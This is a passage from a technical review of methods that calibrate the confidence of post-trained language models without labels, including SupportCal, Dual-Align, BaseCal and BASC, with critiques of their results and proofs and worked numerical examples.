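For SupportCal, Luo and colleagues began with the agreement-only fit and added back a growing share of the disagreement examples, giving each the same weight as an agreement example. On both MedMCQA and MathQA, the ECE, averaged over several models and five random data splits, fell until they had added back roughly 40–60% of the disagreement examples, then rose as the share approached 100%.

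One possible explanation is that some disagreement examples contain useful information. Suppose the post-trained model chooses A with high confidence, while the base model assigns probabilities of 0.42 to B and 0.38 to A. The base model's probabilities suggest that the question is hard and that A is right about 38% of the time. With four options, a finite temperature can lower the post-trained model's confidence in A to 0.38. Agreement examples contain less of this information because they tend to be easier.

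The other, simpler explanation is that if the agreement-only temperature is too low, almost anything that raises it will help at first and do harm later. The 70/30 example from the discussion of the shared temperature produces the same curve, even though its disagreement examples are all identical and so none is more informative than another. The table assumes that the post-trained model is right 73% of the time.

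| Disagreement examples returned | Fitted temperature | Average confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 0.76 | +3 points |
| Half | 3.4 | 0.73 | 0 |
| All | 4.0 | 0.70 | −3 points |

The experiment therefore shows that excluding every disagreement example is too strict, but it doesn't show that some should get more weight than others. Returning a random half of them has the same effect, on average, as returning them all with a weight of 0.5. A constant weight would be the natural baseline for a more elaborate scheme, but the SupportCal tables don't include one.

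### How SupportCal sets the weights

SupportCal first measures how strongly a base model supports the post-trained model's answer:

support = base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer / base model's highest probability

Support is 1 if the base model prefers the same answer and close to 0 if it strongly prefers another. The weight of a disagreement example is the support from the post-trained model's own base model, multiplied by the average support from a few other base models. Agreement examples keep a weight of 1. SupportCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the weighted average of the KL divergence:

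T* = argmin over T > 0 of Σₓ w(x) · KL(x, T) / Σₓ w(x)

The target is still the own base model's probabilities. The other base models affect only the weights.

In these invented examples, the post-trained model always chooses A, and there are two other base models.

| Example | Own base model's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Own support | Support from the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
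| Near-tie | 0.38, 0.42, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Sharp contradiction | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Near-guess | 0.24, 0.28, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.21 |

The near-tie counts almost as much as an agreement example, and the sharp contradiction hardly counts at all. In the near-guess, the base model gives high support to every option, so its support for A means little. This is why the method also uses other base models.

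SupportCal chooses the other base models by trying every combination of a given number from a pool of similarly sized models and keeping the combination with the highest average support on the disagreement examples. This favours models that agree with the post-trained model, whether or not they are right. The pool can also include close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose support may add little independent evidence. For larger models, the pool has only five members, which leaves little choice. If the method uses four references besides the model's own base model, it must use all the others.

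The weights only partly identify the examples that push the temperature towards infinity. An example's boundary margin determines whether its own best temperature is finite, and this margin depends on how the post-trained model ranks all the options. The weight does not account for this ranking. In the sharp contradiction, if the post-trained model's logits for A to D are 3, 2, 0 and 0, the margin is +0.60 and the best temperature is 2.8. If the logits are 3, 0, 2 and 0, the margin is −1.00 and the best temperature is infinite, but the weight is the same.

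Luo and colleagues measured how the weights vary with the sign of the margin:

| Dataset | Average weight, negative margin | Average weight, positive margin |
|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| MedMCQA | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| TweetEval | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The examples that favour an infinite temperature get less weight, but still 59–79% as much as the others.

The size of these weights also matters. On MedMCQA, the weights average between 0.24 and 0.37, so returning every disagreement example adds as much total weight as returning 24–37% of them at full weight. This is less than the 40–60% that gave the lowest ECE. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with SupportCal's weights, the ECE kept falling until they had returned every example. A constant weight of about 0.3 might well have produced the same pattern.

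### What the weighting achieves

SupportCal had a lower average ECE than agreement-only fitting on all three datasets. The figures below use two other base models for MedMCQA and TweetEval, and one for MathQA.

| Dataset | Models | Agreement examples only | SupportCal | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 6.65% | 5.07% | 1.0 points |
| MathQA | 7 | 7.79% | 5.70% | 0.7 points |
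| TweetEval | 6 | 16.59% | 15.06% | 1.7 points |

In this comparison, every model improved on every dataset, though one of them by only 0.03 points. A few large gains account for much of the average improvement. On MedMCQA, Gemma-3-4B's ECE fell from 9.2% to 2.9%, a third of the total improvement across the twelve models. On MathQA, Yi-1.5-9B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 11.3%, more than half of the total across seven models. Changing the number of other base models never moved a model's ECE by more than 0.2 points on these two datasets.

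These results consistently point in the same direction, which is further evidence that agreement-only fitting had usually left the models over-confident. If so, SupportCal is correcting a method that went too far in avoiding under-confidence. Signed gaps between confidence and accuracy would settle this, but Luo and colleagues report only the ECE. They also don't include temperature scaling with labels, so it's unclear how much better a single temperature could do. CAPE still had a lower ECE than SupportCal for three of the seven models on MathQA, including Llama-3-8B (1.8% against 6.1%).

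Luo and colleagues report an ablation that based the weights only on support from the model's own base model. In all five reported cases, this gave a higher ECE than fitting on agreement examples alone.

| Model and dataset | Agreement examples only | Own support only | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MedMCQA | 1.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, MedMCQA | 2.7% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, MathQA | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
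| Qwen2.5-14B, MathQA | 6.1% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MathQA | 7.5% | 9.2% | 7.4% |

They chose these cases because own support did worse than the full method, so the table doesn't show how often that happens. It also doesn't establish that the other base models supply useful information. Their average support is never above 1, so removing it can only increase the weights. The larger weights alone may have raised the temperature past its best value and left these models under-confident. A fairer test would scale both sets of weights to the same average.

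### Where the two models part

Dual-Align, later renamed DiCal, searches the models' intermediate layers for the cause of a disagreement. A language model passes its internal representation of the text through a stack of layers and computes the logits from the output of the last one. The *logit lens* applies the same final calculation to the output of an earlier layer, which gives provisional probabilities for the answer options at that layer.

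Luo and colleagues compared these probabilities in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. They used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

On agreement examples, the divergence stayed small through the layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. Luo and colleagues call this *confidence drift*. On disagreement examples, the divergence was small in the early layers and jumped at an intermediate layer. They call this *process drift*.

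Some increase is unavoidable when two models end with different answers, so the informative finding is that it is sudden. The similarity of the early layers is weaker evidence, since the logit lens may find little information about the answer there in either model. Separately, *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi) studied several open-weight models on MMLU and found a distinct phase in the later layers that corrects the models' confidence. This supports looking inside the models, but it doesn't test the measure that Dual-Align uses.

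### The layer loss

Dual-Align calculates four quantities for each question:

1. The *peak divergence layer* is the layer at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence increases most over the previous layer.
2. The *inferential stability entropy* (ISE) measures how evenly the logit of the model's chosen option is spread over the layers from that point on. If vₗ is this logit at layer l, a softmax over layers gives rₗ = exp(vₗ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T), and ISE(T) = −Σₗ rₗ ln rₗ.
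3. The *layer loss* is the squared difference between the two models' ISE, with the temperature applied only to the post-trained model.
4. The *mixing weight*, δ, is the size of the increase in divergence at the peak divergence layer.

The loss for the question is then

L(T) = (1 − δ) · KL divergence + δ · (ISE_post(T) − ISE_base)²

Dual-Align finds the single temperature that minimises the average of this loss over all questions.

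Here is an invented case with four layers after the split:

| | Logits of the chosen option | ISE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 0.60 |
| Post-trained model, T = 1 | 6, 8, 12, 18 | 0.02 |
| Post-trained model, T = 3.1 | 1.9, 2.6, 3.9, 5.8 | 0.60 |
| Same logit at every layer | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.39 |

The layer loss has a finite best temperature even when the models predict different answers. As the temperature rises, the post-trained model's ISE increases from near zero towards its maximum, the logarithm of the number of layers. The base model's ISE normally lies between these values, so some finite temperature matches it exactly. This removes the main reason disagreement examples drive the temperature too high under the KL divergence.

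The KL term remains in the loss, though. In the earlier two-option disagreement, the base model gives the options probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70 and the post-trained model gives them 0.88 and 0.12, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.27. Even if all of that divergence appeared at one layer, the KL term would keep 73% of the weight. If each model were 99% sure of a different answer, the divergence would be 0.92 and the KL term's weight could fall to 8%. Dual-Align therefore resembles SupportCal in giving the KL term less weight when the models disagree most sharply.

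Luo and colleagues' explanation of the ISE doesn't fit its formula. They interpret a low value as a sign that the model commits early and then keeps a rigid, uniform level of confidence. But a logit that is uniform across layers gives the highest possible ISE, as the last row of the table shows. A low ISE means the logit is much larger at one layer than at the others.

They also found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct combined extreme confidence with very low ISE, while its base model did not. Large logits in the final layers would produce both, so this pattern may reflect logit size rather than a different way of reaching decisions. The loss can still work, but this weakens the argument that it addresses the root cause of over-confidence.

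### Results on MMLU and MedMCQA

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Dual-Align had lower ECE than agreement-only fitting in every comparison. The reduction was larger on MMLU for Llama and Qwen, and on MedMCQA for Gemma.

| Model | Dataset | Agreement examples only | Dual-Align | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MMLU | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
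| Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | MMLU | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 5.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 26.9% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

Dual-Align kept its advantage for Llama on MMLU across four prompt wordings, with an ECE between 1.4% and 3.4%, compared with 5.1% to 7.8% for agreement-only fitting. It helped other sizes of Qwen2.5 much less than the 14B model. On MMLU, it lowered the 7B model's ECE from 10.3% to 9.4% and the 32B model's from 11.0% to 9.2%, leaving both far above the 14B model's 2.4%.

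For Gemma on MMLU, Dual-Align and labelled scaling have almost the same ECE and the same worst-bin error of 18.1 points, which suggests that their temperatures are almost the same. But their Brier scores, 0.379 and 0.359, are too far apart for that, so at least one of these numbers may be wrong.

Luo and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the loss on Llama and MMLU:

| Loss | ECE |
|---|---|
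| Layer loss on all questions | 6.1% ± 2.0 |
| KL divergence on agreement examples, layer loss on disagreement examples | 5.5% ± 0.9 |
| Dual-Align | 2.9% ± 0.3 |

Naive alignment, which uses the KL divergence on all questions, gave an error of 10.3%. Because only one temperature is fitted, a mixture of two losses usually gives a temperature between those that each loss gives alone. If that happened here, the mixture's lower error means that the two losses err in opposite directions. Naive alignment probably leaves Llama under-confident, in which case the layer loss alone leaves it over-confident. The mixture may therefore do well partly because the two errors offset each other, and the balance could be different on another model. This may be why the gains for the 7B and 32B Qwen models are so small.

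Finding the split separately for each question seems to matter less than starting late in the network. In another ablation, starting the layer loss a quarter of the way through the layers gave an ECE of 4.7%, and starting halfway gave 4.9%. Starting three quarters of the way through gave 2.8% ± 0.5, and choosing the layer for each question gave 2.4% ± 0.6. That 0.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, although Luo and colleagues describe choosing the layer for each question as substantially better than any fixed layer. The main result for the same model and dataset was 2.9%, slightly worse than the fixed three-quarter start.

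### Whether matching the layers gives the right confidence

Luo and colleagues support Dual-Align with an upper bound on the calibration error:

E(T) ≤ average of w(x) · (ISE_post(x, T) − ISE_base(x))² + C

Here E(T) is the average squared difference between the post-trained model's confidence and its true probability of being right, w(x) is a weight for each question, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the temperature. Reducing the mismatch in ISE lowers the upper bound on the calibration error, but the bound can't fall below C.

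The derivation has three steps.

1. Assume that each question has an ideal temperature, κ(x), at which the post-trained model's confidence equals its probability of being right. The confidence error at any other temperature is then at most a quarter of the final logit gap times |1/T − 1/κ|.
2. Assume that the post-trained model's ISE changes at no less than some minimum rate as 1/T changes. The difference between its ISE at T and at κ then limits how far T can be from κ.
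3. The ISE at κ is unknown, because κ depends on how often the model is right. Replace it with the base model's ISE and put the difference between them into C.

The constant is therefore

C = average of w(x) · (ISE_post(x, κ(x)) − ISE_base(x))²

Luo and colleagues describe C as benign because it is small when the base model is a reliable reference for stability. But whether the base model is a reliable reference is the question that the bound would need to answer. The constant also depends on the post-trained model's accuracy, through κ, and nothing in the method measures or reduces it. One of the paper's stated assumptions, that κ is some function of the base model's ISE, would connect the two. The proof never uses this assumption, and it wouldn't make C small anyway. (The third step also needs a factor of 2 on the right-hand side, which makes the bound looser but doesn't change its meaning.)

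The assumption of an ideal temperature is strong for over-confident models. In the proof's formula for confidence, no positive temperature can lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below 0.5. The bound therefore doesn't cover questions that the model answers with a confidence of 0.9 but gets right only 40% of the time. This probably happens most on disagreement examples.

The four-layer example shows that C can hide under-confidence. Suppose the question has two options and the final logit gap is 4. At the matching temperature of 3.1, the post-trained model's confidence is 0.78, which is calibrated if it answers 78% of such questions correctly. But if post-training raises its accuracy to 90% and leaves the logits unchanged, the ISE still matches perfectly and the fitted temperature is still 3.1, so the model is under-confident by 12 points.

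SupportCal has the same limitation. Its weights and target come entirely from the models' probabilities, so they would stay the same even if the post-trained model's answers were right more often. Both methods can keep disagreement examples from pushing the temperature too high, but neither can detect under-confidence that comes from the accuracy gap. Detecting it requires some labelled questions. Roughly 320 would be enough to estimate the signed gap to within 5 points for a model that is right about 70% of the time.

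## Matching a different signal: the base model's view of the given answer, or the model's agreement with itself

The methods so far all fit a temperature to the base model's probabilities, which causes problems when the two models choose different answers. BaseCal, which Tan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, uses the probability the base model gives to the post-trained model's answer rather than to its own. The confidence then always refers to the answer that was given, so examples where the models disagree need no special treatment. Another approach doesn't use the base model and estimates confidence from how often the post-trained model repeats its answer.

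### Re-scoring the answer

In the simpler version of BaseCal, the base model processes the question followed by the post-trained model's response. At each position it gives some probability to the token that comes next in the response, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence:

confidence = (1/n) Σₜ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. On a multiple-choice question the response is a single letter, so the confidence is the base model's probability for the chosen option. If the post-trained model chooses A and the base model assigns A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, the confidence is 0.3. With two options, no temperature could produce a confidence that low for the chosen answer.

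Re-scoring also works for free-form answers. Agreement-only fitting (DACA) is hard to use there, because the two models rarely produce exactly the same tokens.

Running the base model on every response takes extra computation, so Tan and colleagues developed a version that imitates the base model instead. A language model calculates its token probabilities by applying an output layer to its final *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers ran both models on the same responses to as many as 10,000 unlabelled questions, then trained a linear map, or projection, from the post-trained model's hidden states to the base model's. For each new response, they apply this map to the post-trained model's hidden states, then apply the base model's output layer to estimate the base model's token probabilities. The post-trained model still writes the responses,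 so its answers don't change.

### Results on short answers

On MMLU, re-scoring had a lower ECE than DACA for all three models that Tan and colleagues tested. The projection did better than DACA on two of them.

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Re-scoring | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.7% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.7% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 8.9% |
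| Olmo2-7B-Instruct | 24.7% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

Re-scoring also had a better Brier score than DACA on all three, for example 0.147 against 0.180 for Llama. This makes sense because a temperature lowers confidence everywhere, while re-scoring lowers it specifically where the models disagree, which is where the post-trained model is usually less accurate.

The free-form results are much less even. The table gives the range of ECE across the same three models.

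| Question set | Uncorrected | Re-scoring | Projection | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17–34% | 3–11% | 3–14% | 2–9% |
| WebQuestions | 36–45% | 16–20% | 18–21% | 7–9% |
| Natural Questions | 44–56% | 23–32% | 25–34% | 5–13% |
| SQuAD | 45–60% | 21–32% | 24–41% | 6–10% |

Tan and colleagues published calibration plots only for TriviaQA, so the direction of the large errors in the last two rows isn't shown, but it is probably over-confidence. On SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an uncorrected ECE of 60%. If that error is over-confidence, as it is on TriviaQA, the model can be right at most 40% of the time, since confidence can't exceed 100%. The ECE after re-scoring is 32%. If this were under-confidence, the average confidence would be 8% or less, which is implausibly low for an average token probability. The same argument is weaker for Olmo2, where the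 average confidence could be as high as 34%.

Averaging over tokens is a likely reason for the over-confidence. Suppose the answer is "Marie Curie", and the base model gives 0.40 to the first name and 0.98 to the surname. The average is 0.69, but the probability of the whole answer is only 0.39. Later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones, so they raise the average without making the answer more likely to be right. MMLU answers have only one token, so MMLU is the cleaner test of the idea.

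The projection adds some uncertainty of its own. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network cut Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA from 13.9% to 5.0%, but raised Llama's from 3.9% to 15.3%. Without labels, a user would not know which version to choose. On the other hand, the projection, unlike labelled temperature scaling, did as well on question sets it had not seen in training as on those it had. (Its errors on three of the four sets were already large, so there was less to lose.)

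### How under-confidence can return

Post-training may teach a model an answer that the base model considers unlikely. Re-scoring then gives this correct answer a low confidence.

The earlier example with 1,000 two-option questions, in which the base model is calibrated and always has a confidence of 0.70, shows the effect.

| | Questions | Post-trained model's accuracy | Copying the base model's confidence | Re-scoring |
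|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 700 | 82.9% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Models disagree | 300 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 76% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Signed gap | | | −6 points | −18 points |

Re-scoring makes the under-confidence three times as large. For single-token answers and a calibrated base model, the general formula is

signed gap = (a_base − a_post) − π · (c_base − s)

The first term is the accuracy gap. In the second, c_base is the base model's average confidence on disagreement examples, and s is the average probability it gives to the post-trained model's answers on those examples. Since c_base is at least as large as s, re-scoring never produces a higher average confidence than copying.

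The formula gives zero when the post-trained model's choices contain no information beyond the base model's probabilities. Suppose post-training had only changed answers at random, so that both models were right on 70% of the questions where they agree, and the post-trained model was right on 30% of the rest. Its accuracy would then be 58%, the same as the average confidence from re-scoring. In effect, re-scoring assumes that a changed answer is probably a mistake, which is right only if post-training damaged the model rather than teaching it something.

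On MMLU, the ECE was 3.8–4.7%, so any under-confidence can be no larger than that. This is less than the formula would suggest, given that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 6 points. Either the gain was smaller with Tan and colleagues' prompt, which included five worked examples, or the base model was over-confident enough to offset part of the gain.

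### Base models and long reasoning

The effect should be strongest in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and solve many problems that their base models can't. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel tested this with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model's base model score either the final answer alone or the whole response, including the reasoning. For comparison, they measured *self-consistency*, the share of 100 further responses that reached the same final answer.

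The calibration errors below are averages over the five models. They use a variant of the ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Base model, final answer only | Base model, whole response | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91% | 80.7% | 40.1% | 3.7% |
| PolyMath (maths in eight languages) | 85% | 67.5% | 36.2% | 6.4% |
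| SciQ (science) | 61% | 60.8% | 24.5% | 16.8% |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 47.9% | 24.5% | 12.3% |
| WebQuestions | 38% | 34.6% | 13.6% | 20.4% |

Self-consistency was better calibrated everywhere except on WebQuestions, where scoring the whole response had the lower error.

The base models' scores on GSM8K must be far too low. Because 91% of the answers are right, over-confidence alone could produce an error of at most 30% on this measure, but the actual errors are 40% and 81%.

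The errors for the final answer alone also fall almost in step with accuracy. Over-confidence would produce the opposite pattern, since it can be larger when accuracy is low. If the base models gave almost every answer a probability near zero, the error would equal the accuracy, and on the last three datasets it nearly does. So under-confidence probably explains the errors on all five datasets. Format may be part of the cause, because a base model is unlikely to give a high probability to a final answer without the working.

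Scores for the whole response are less extreme but no more useful. Their Brier scores lie between 0.235 and 0.287, close to the 0.25 that a model would get by always reporting 0.5. On every dataset, a correct answer was more likely than not to score lower than a wrong one. Adjusting the temperature wouldn't fix that, because it can't reverse the ranking.

These results show that a base model can be unreliable at evaluating responses it could not have produced. They don't contradict BaseCal's results on MMLU, where the answers are single letters.

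### Learning confidence from pairs of responses

Self-consistency is expensive if every question needs 100 responses. Zollo and colleagues propose *Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration* (BASC), which needs two responses per question during fitting and only one afterwards:

1. Sample two independent responses to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions.
2. Record 1 if their final answers agree and 0 if they differ.
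3. Calculate a score for the first response, such as the average probability of its tokens.
4. Fit a step function that never decreases, from the score to the rate of agreement.
5. In use, generate one response, calculate its score and read its confidence from the step function.

A single pair is weak evidence of a question's self-consistency, but averaging over many pairs gives a useful estimate for the group. If 35 of 50 pairs with similar scores agree, the average self-consistency of those questions is about 70%, though the value for each question remains unknown.

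*Isotonic regression* fits the steps. It sorts the questions by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower agreement rate. If six questions, from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 0.5. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC on 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets, with 400 questions for fitting and 600 for testing. A second version of BASC trains its own score on the model's hidden states before fitting the steps. The figures are ordinary ECE.

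| Source of confidence | Maths | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 10.2% | 29.3% |
| BASC on token probabilities | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| BASC on a trained score | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Self-consistency over 100 responses | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| Trained score and steps, fitted with labels | 3.8% | 6.4% |

BASC comes close to the labelled version on maths but does clearly worse on question answering. The trained score separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than token probabilities do, and it works better on new kinds of question. When Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC on one maths dataset and used it on the other, it had an ECE of 14.0% with token probabilities, worse than the 10.1% with no correction, and 9.5% with the trained score.

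### What the guarantee covers

BASC has a mathematical guarantee that the temperature methods lack. It comes from Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, who prove that isotonic regression on outcomes of 0 and 1 can produce only a limited number of steps. For 400 questions the maximum is about 50. Most steps must therefore pool several questions, which keeps their averages reasonably close to the true rates. As the number of questions n grows, the calibration error shrinks at least as fast as

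n^(−1/6) · √(log n)

apart from a constant factor. This holds whatever the distribution of the data and however poor the score, provided that the later questions come from the same source. But the rate is slow. At n = 400 the expression is still 0.90, which is of no practical use as a limit on an error that can't exceed 1. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose at the sizes they tested, where BASC did much better.

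A more serious limitation is that the guarantee concerns agreement, not accuracy. The signed gap splits into two parts:

signed gap = (average confidence − average self-consistency) + (average self-consistency − accuracy)

More unlabelled questions shrink the first part but leave the second unchanged. Here is an invented case in which two models produce identical agreement data but differ in accuracy:

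| | Questions | Pairs that agree | Accuracy of model 1 | Accuracy of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 75 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Right answer 60% of the time, otherwise a new wrong answer each time | 25 | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| All questions | 100 | 84% | 75% | 90% |
| Signed gap | | | +9 points | −6 points |

Model 1 repeats the same error on 15 questions. BASC counts these repeated errors as agreement, which leaves the model over-confident by 9 points. Model 2 never repeats an error and is left under-confident by 6 points, because two responses to a harder question agree only when both are right, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If both models had the same agreement data, BASC would give them the same confidence.

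The example also suggests why BASC can have a lower ECE than the 100-response measure it approximates, as it does on question answering. For model 1, exact self-consistency is 20 points too high on the answers that never change and 40 points too low on the correct answers to the harder questions, which gives an ECE of 21%. If BASC's score did not distinguish the two groups, it would be 0.84 for every answer. The opposite errors would partly cancel, and the ECE would be 9%.

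Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reason step by step were under-confident on GSM8K and over-confident on OpenMathInstruct, a set of mostly competition-level problems. They measured the accuracy of the most common answer of 50 responses, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single response, so the under-confidence would be smaller by BASC's definition.

Repeated errors may also become a larger share of all errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On SciQ, the number of these errors stayed level or rose slightly with model size, while other errors became much rarer. A detector based on the variety of sampled answers detected the other errors well, but did roughly as well as guessing, or worse, on self-consistent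 ones. A second model may help, since different models rarely share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

### How many labels measure the gap

*Calibration without Ground Truth* proves a more general limit on what a reference model can achieve. If some set of true answers would make both models calibrated, no correction based only on their probabilities can guarantee an improvement. The post-trained model may still be badly calibrated, but detecting this would require labels.

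With labels, the signed gap is simple to measure. Its uncertainty depends on how much the difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) varies from question to question. The variance of this difference equals the Brier score minus the square of the signed gap, and the second term is usually small enough to ignore. For a 95% interval of ±h, the number of labels needed is therefore about

n = 1.96² · Brier score / h²

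| Brier score | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 140 | 380 | 860 |
| 0.16 | 250 | 680 | 1,540 |
| 0.21 | 320 | 900 | 2,020 |
| 0.25 | 380 | 1,070 | 2,400 |

BASC's average Brier score was about 0.16, so roughly 700 labels would be enough to measure its signed gap to within 3 points. Someone without an estimate of the Brier score could plan for about 1,100 labels.

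Finding the direction of a large error takes fewer labels. At a Brier score of 0.16, about 125 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. A gap of 6 points, similar to the accuracy gap for Llama 3.1 8B, needs about 350. As with fitting a temperature, the labels must come from the kind of questions the model will face.

One labelled set can test several methods, because fitting a temperature, re-scoring and BASC all leave the model's answers unchanged and each answer needs checking only once. The labels can also be used to fit a correction directly, in place of the label-free method. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests this on a model that makes several kinds of decision, with a separate correction for each. With 10 labels per kind, temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 8.9%, and 320 labels lowered it only to 7.8%. *Platt scaling*, which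 fits two numbers instead of one, overtook it at 40 labels per kind and reached 4.6% at 320. A few dozen labels may therefore be enough to fit a temperature for one task, although several hundred are needed to show that the average gap is small.

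## Other calibration methods that overshoot, and what they share

Any change to a model, or to the questions it faces, moves the signed gap in two ways:

new signed gap = old signed gap + change in average confidence − change in accuracy

A calibrated model therefore becomes under-confident if its accuracy rises more than its confidence, or if its confidence falls more than its accuracy. Naive alignment can cause both, because of the accuracy gap and the disagreement examples. Several other methods also overshoot, though not always for the same reasons.

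### Training that holds a model near its original

The closest parallel to naive alignment comes from image recognition. OpenAI's CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with text labels such as "a photo of a dog". *Prompt tuning* replaces the fixed words around the class name with words learned from a few labelled pictures per class. CoOp trains these words only to classify correctly. KgCoOp adds a penalty for moving the labels' internal representations away from those of the original prompt.

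Wang, Li and Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, compared the two methods on 11 image datasets. They tuned on half of each dataset's classes and tested on both halves.

| | Accuracy, trained classes | ECE, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.5% | 3.6% | 74.3% | 4.6% |
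| CoOp | 83.0% | 3.1% | 61.7% | 14.6% |
| KgCoOp | 82.3% | 5.8% | 72.2% | 4.5% |

CoOp raises confidence on all classes, which is appropriate for the trained classes but leaves the model over-confident on the new ones. KgCoOp makes the model under-confident on the trained classes, because its penalty holds confidence near the original level while accuracy on those classes rises by 12.8 points. Reliability diagrams for a dataset of car models show this under-confidence.

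The accuracy gap is the cause here too, with the original CLIP as the reference model. The second cause is absent because KgCoOp doesn't fit a temperature. The penalty also constrains confidence less than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it unchanged. If confidence were unchanged, the model would be under-confident by roughly 13 points, but an ECE of 5.8% means the average gap is at most 5.8 points. Average confidence must therefore have risen by at least 3 points, and by about 7 if the original model was calibrated.

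Adding the same penalty to two other prompt-tuning methods raised their ECE on trained classes from 2.8% to 4.0% and from 2.6% to 4.0%, which is good evidence that the penalty causes the miscalibration. Wang and colleagues' fix applies the penalty to related words from a dictionary instead of to the trained classes. With CoOp, this lowered the ECE on new classes from 14.6% to 6.5% without harming the trained ones. Adding the fix to KgCoOp didn't help the trained classes (ECE went from 5.8% to 6.1%), presumably because KgCoOp's own penalty was still in place. *M-PFT* (2026), which tests nine prompt-tuning methods on 15 datasets, still describes under-confidence on trained classes and over-confidence on new ones as typical.

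### Students that copy a weaker teacher

In *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. Distilling a weak teacher into a strong student resembles naive alignment, except that distillation can change the student's answers and a temperature can't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that a student which always agrees with its teacher has exactly the teacher's accuracy, so perfect copying leaves no accuracy gap. The student becomes under-confident only if it copies the teacher's confidence but keeps better answers.

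Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained larger GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the less harmful of two responses, using the predictions of a teacher, the smallest model in each family. With longer training, the students' accuracy and ECE both fell towards the teacher's, and the largest GPT-2 ended up less accurate than its teacher. The students did not become under-confident.

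Yao and colleagues also state a theorem that can't hold in general. It would rule out a large overshoot whenever the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's. Suppose a teacher assigns a probability of 0.51 to one of two options and is right 51% of the time, while the student assigns 0.51 to the correct option every time. The KL divergence averages only 0.0004, so the theorem would put the two ECEs within 2 points of each other. But the teacher's ECE is zero and the student's is 49%, because the student has the same confidence as the teacher and is far more accurate.

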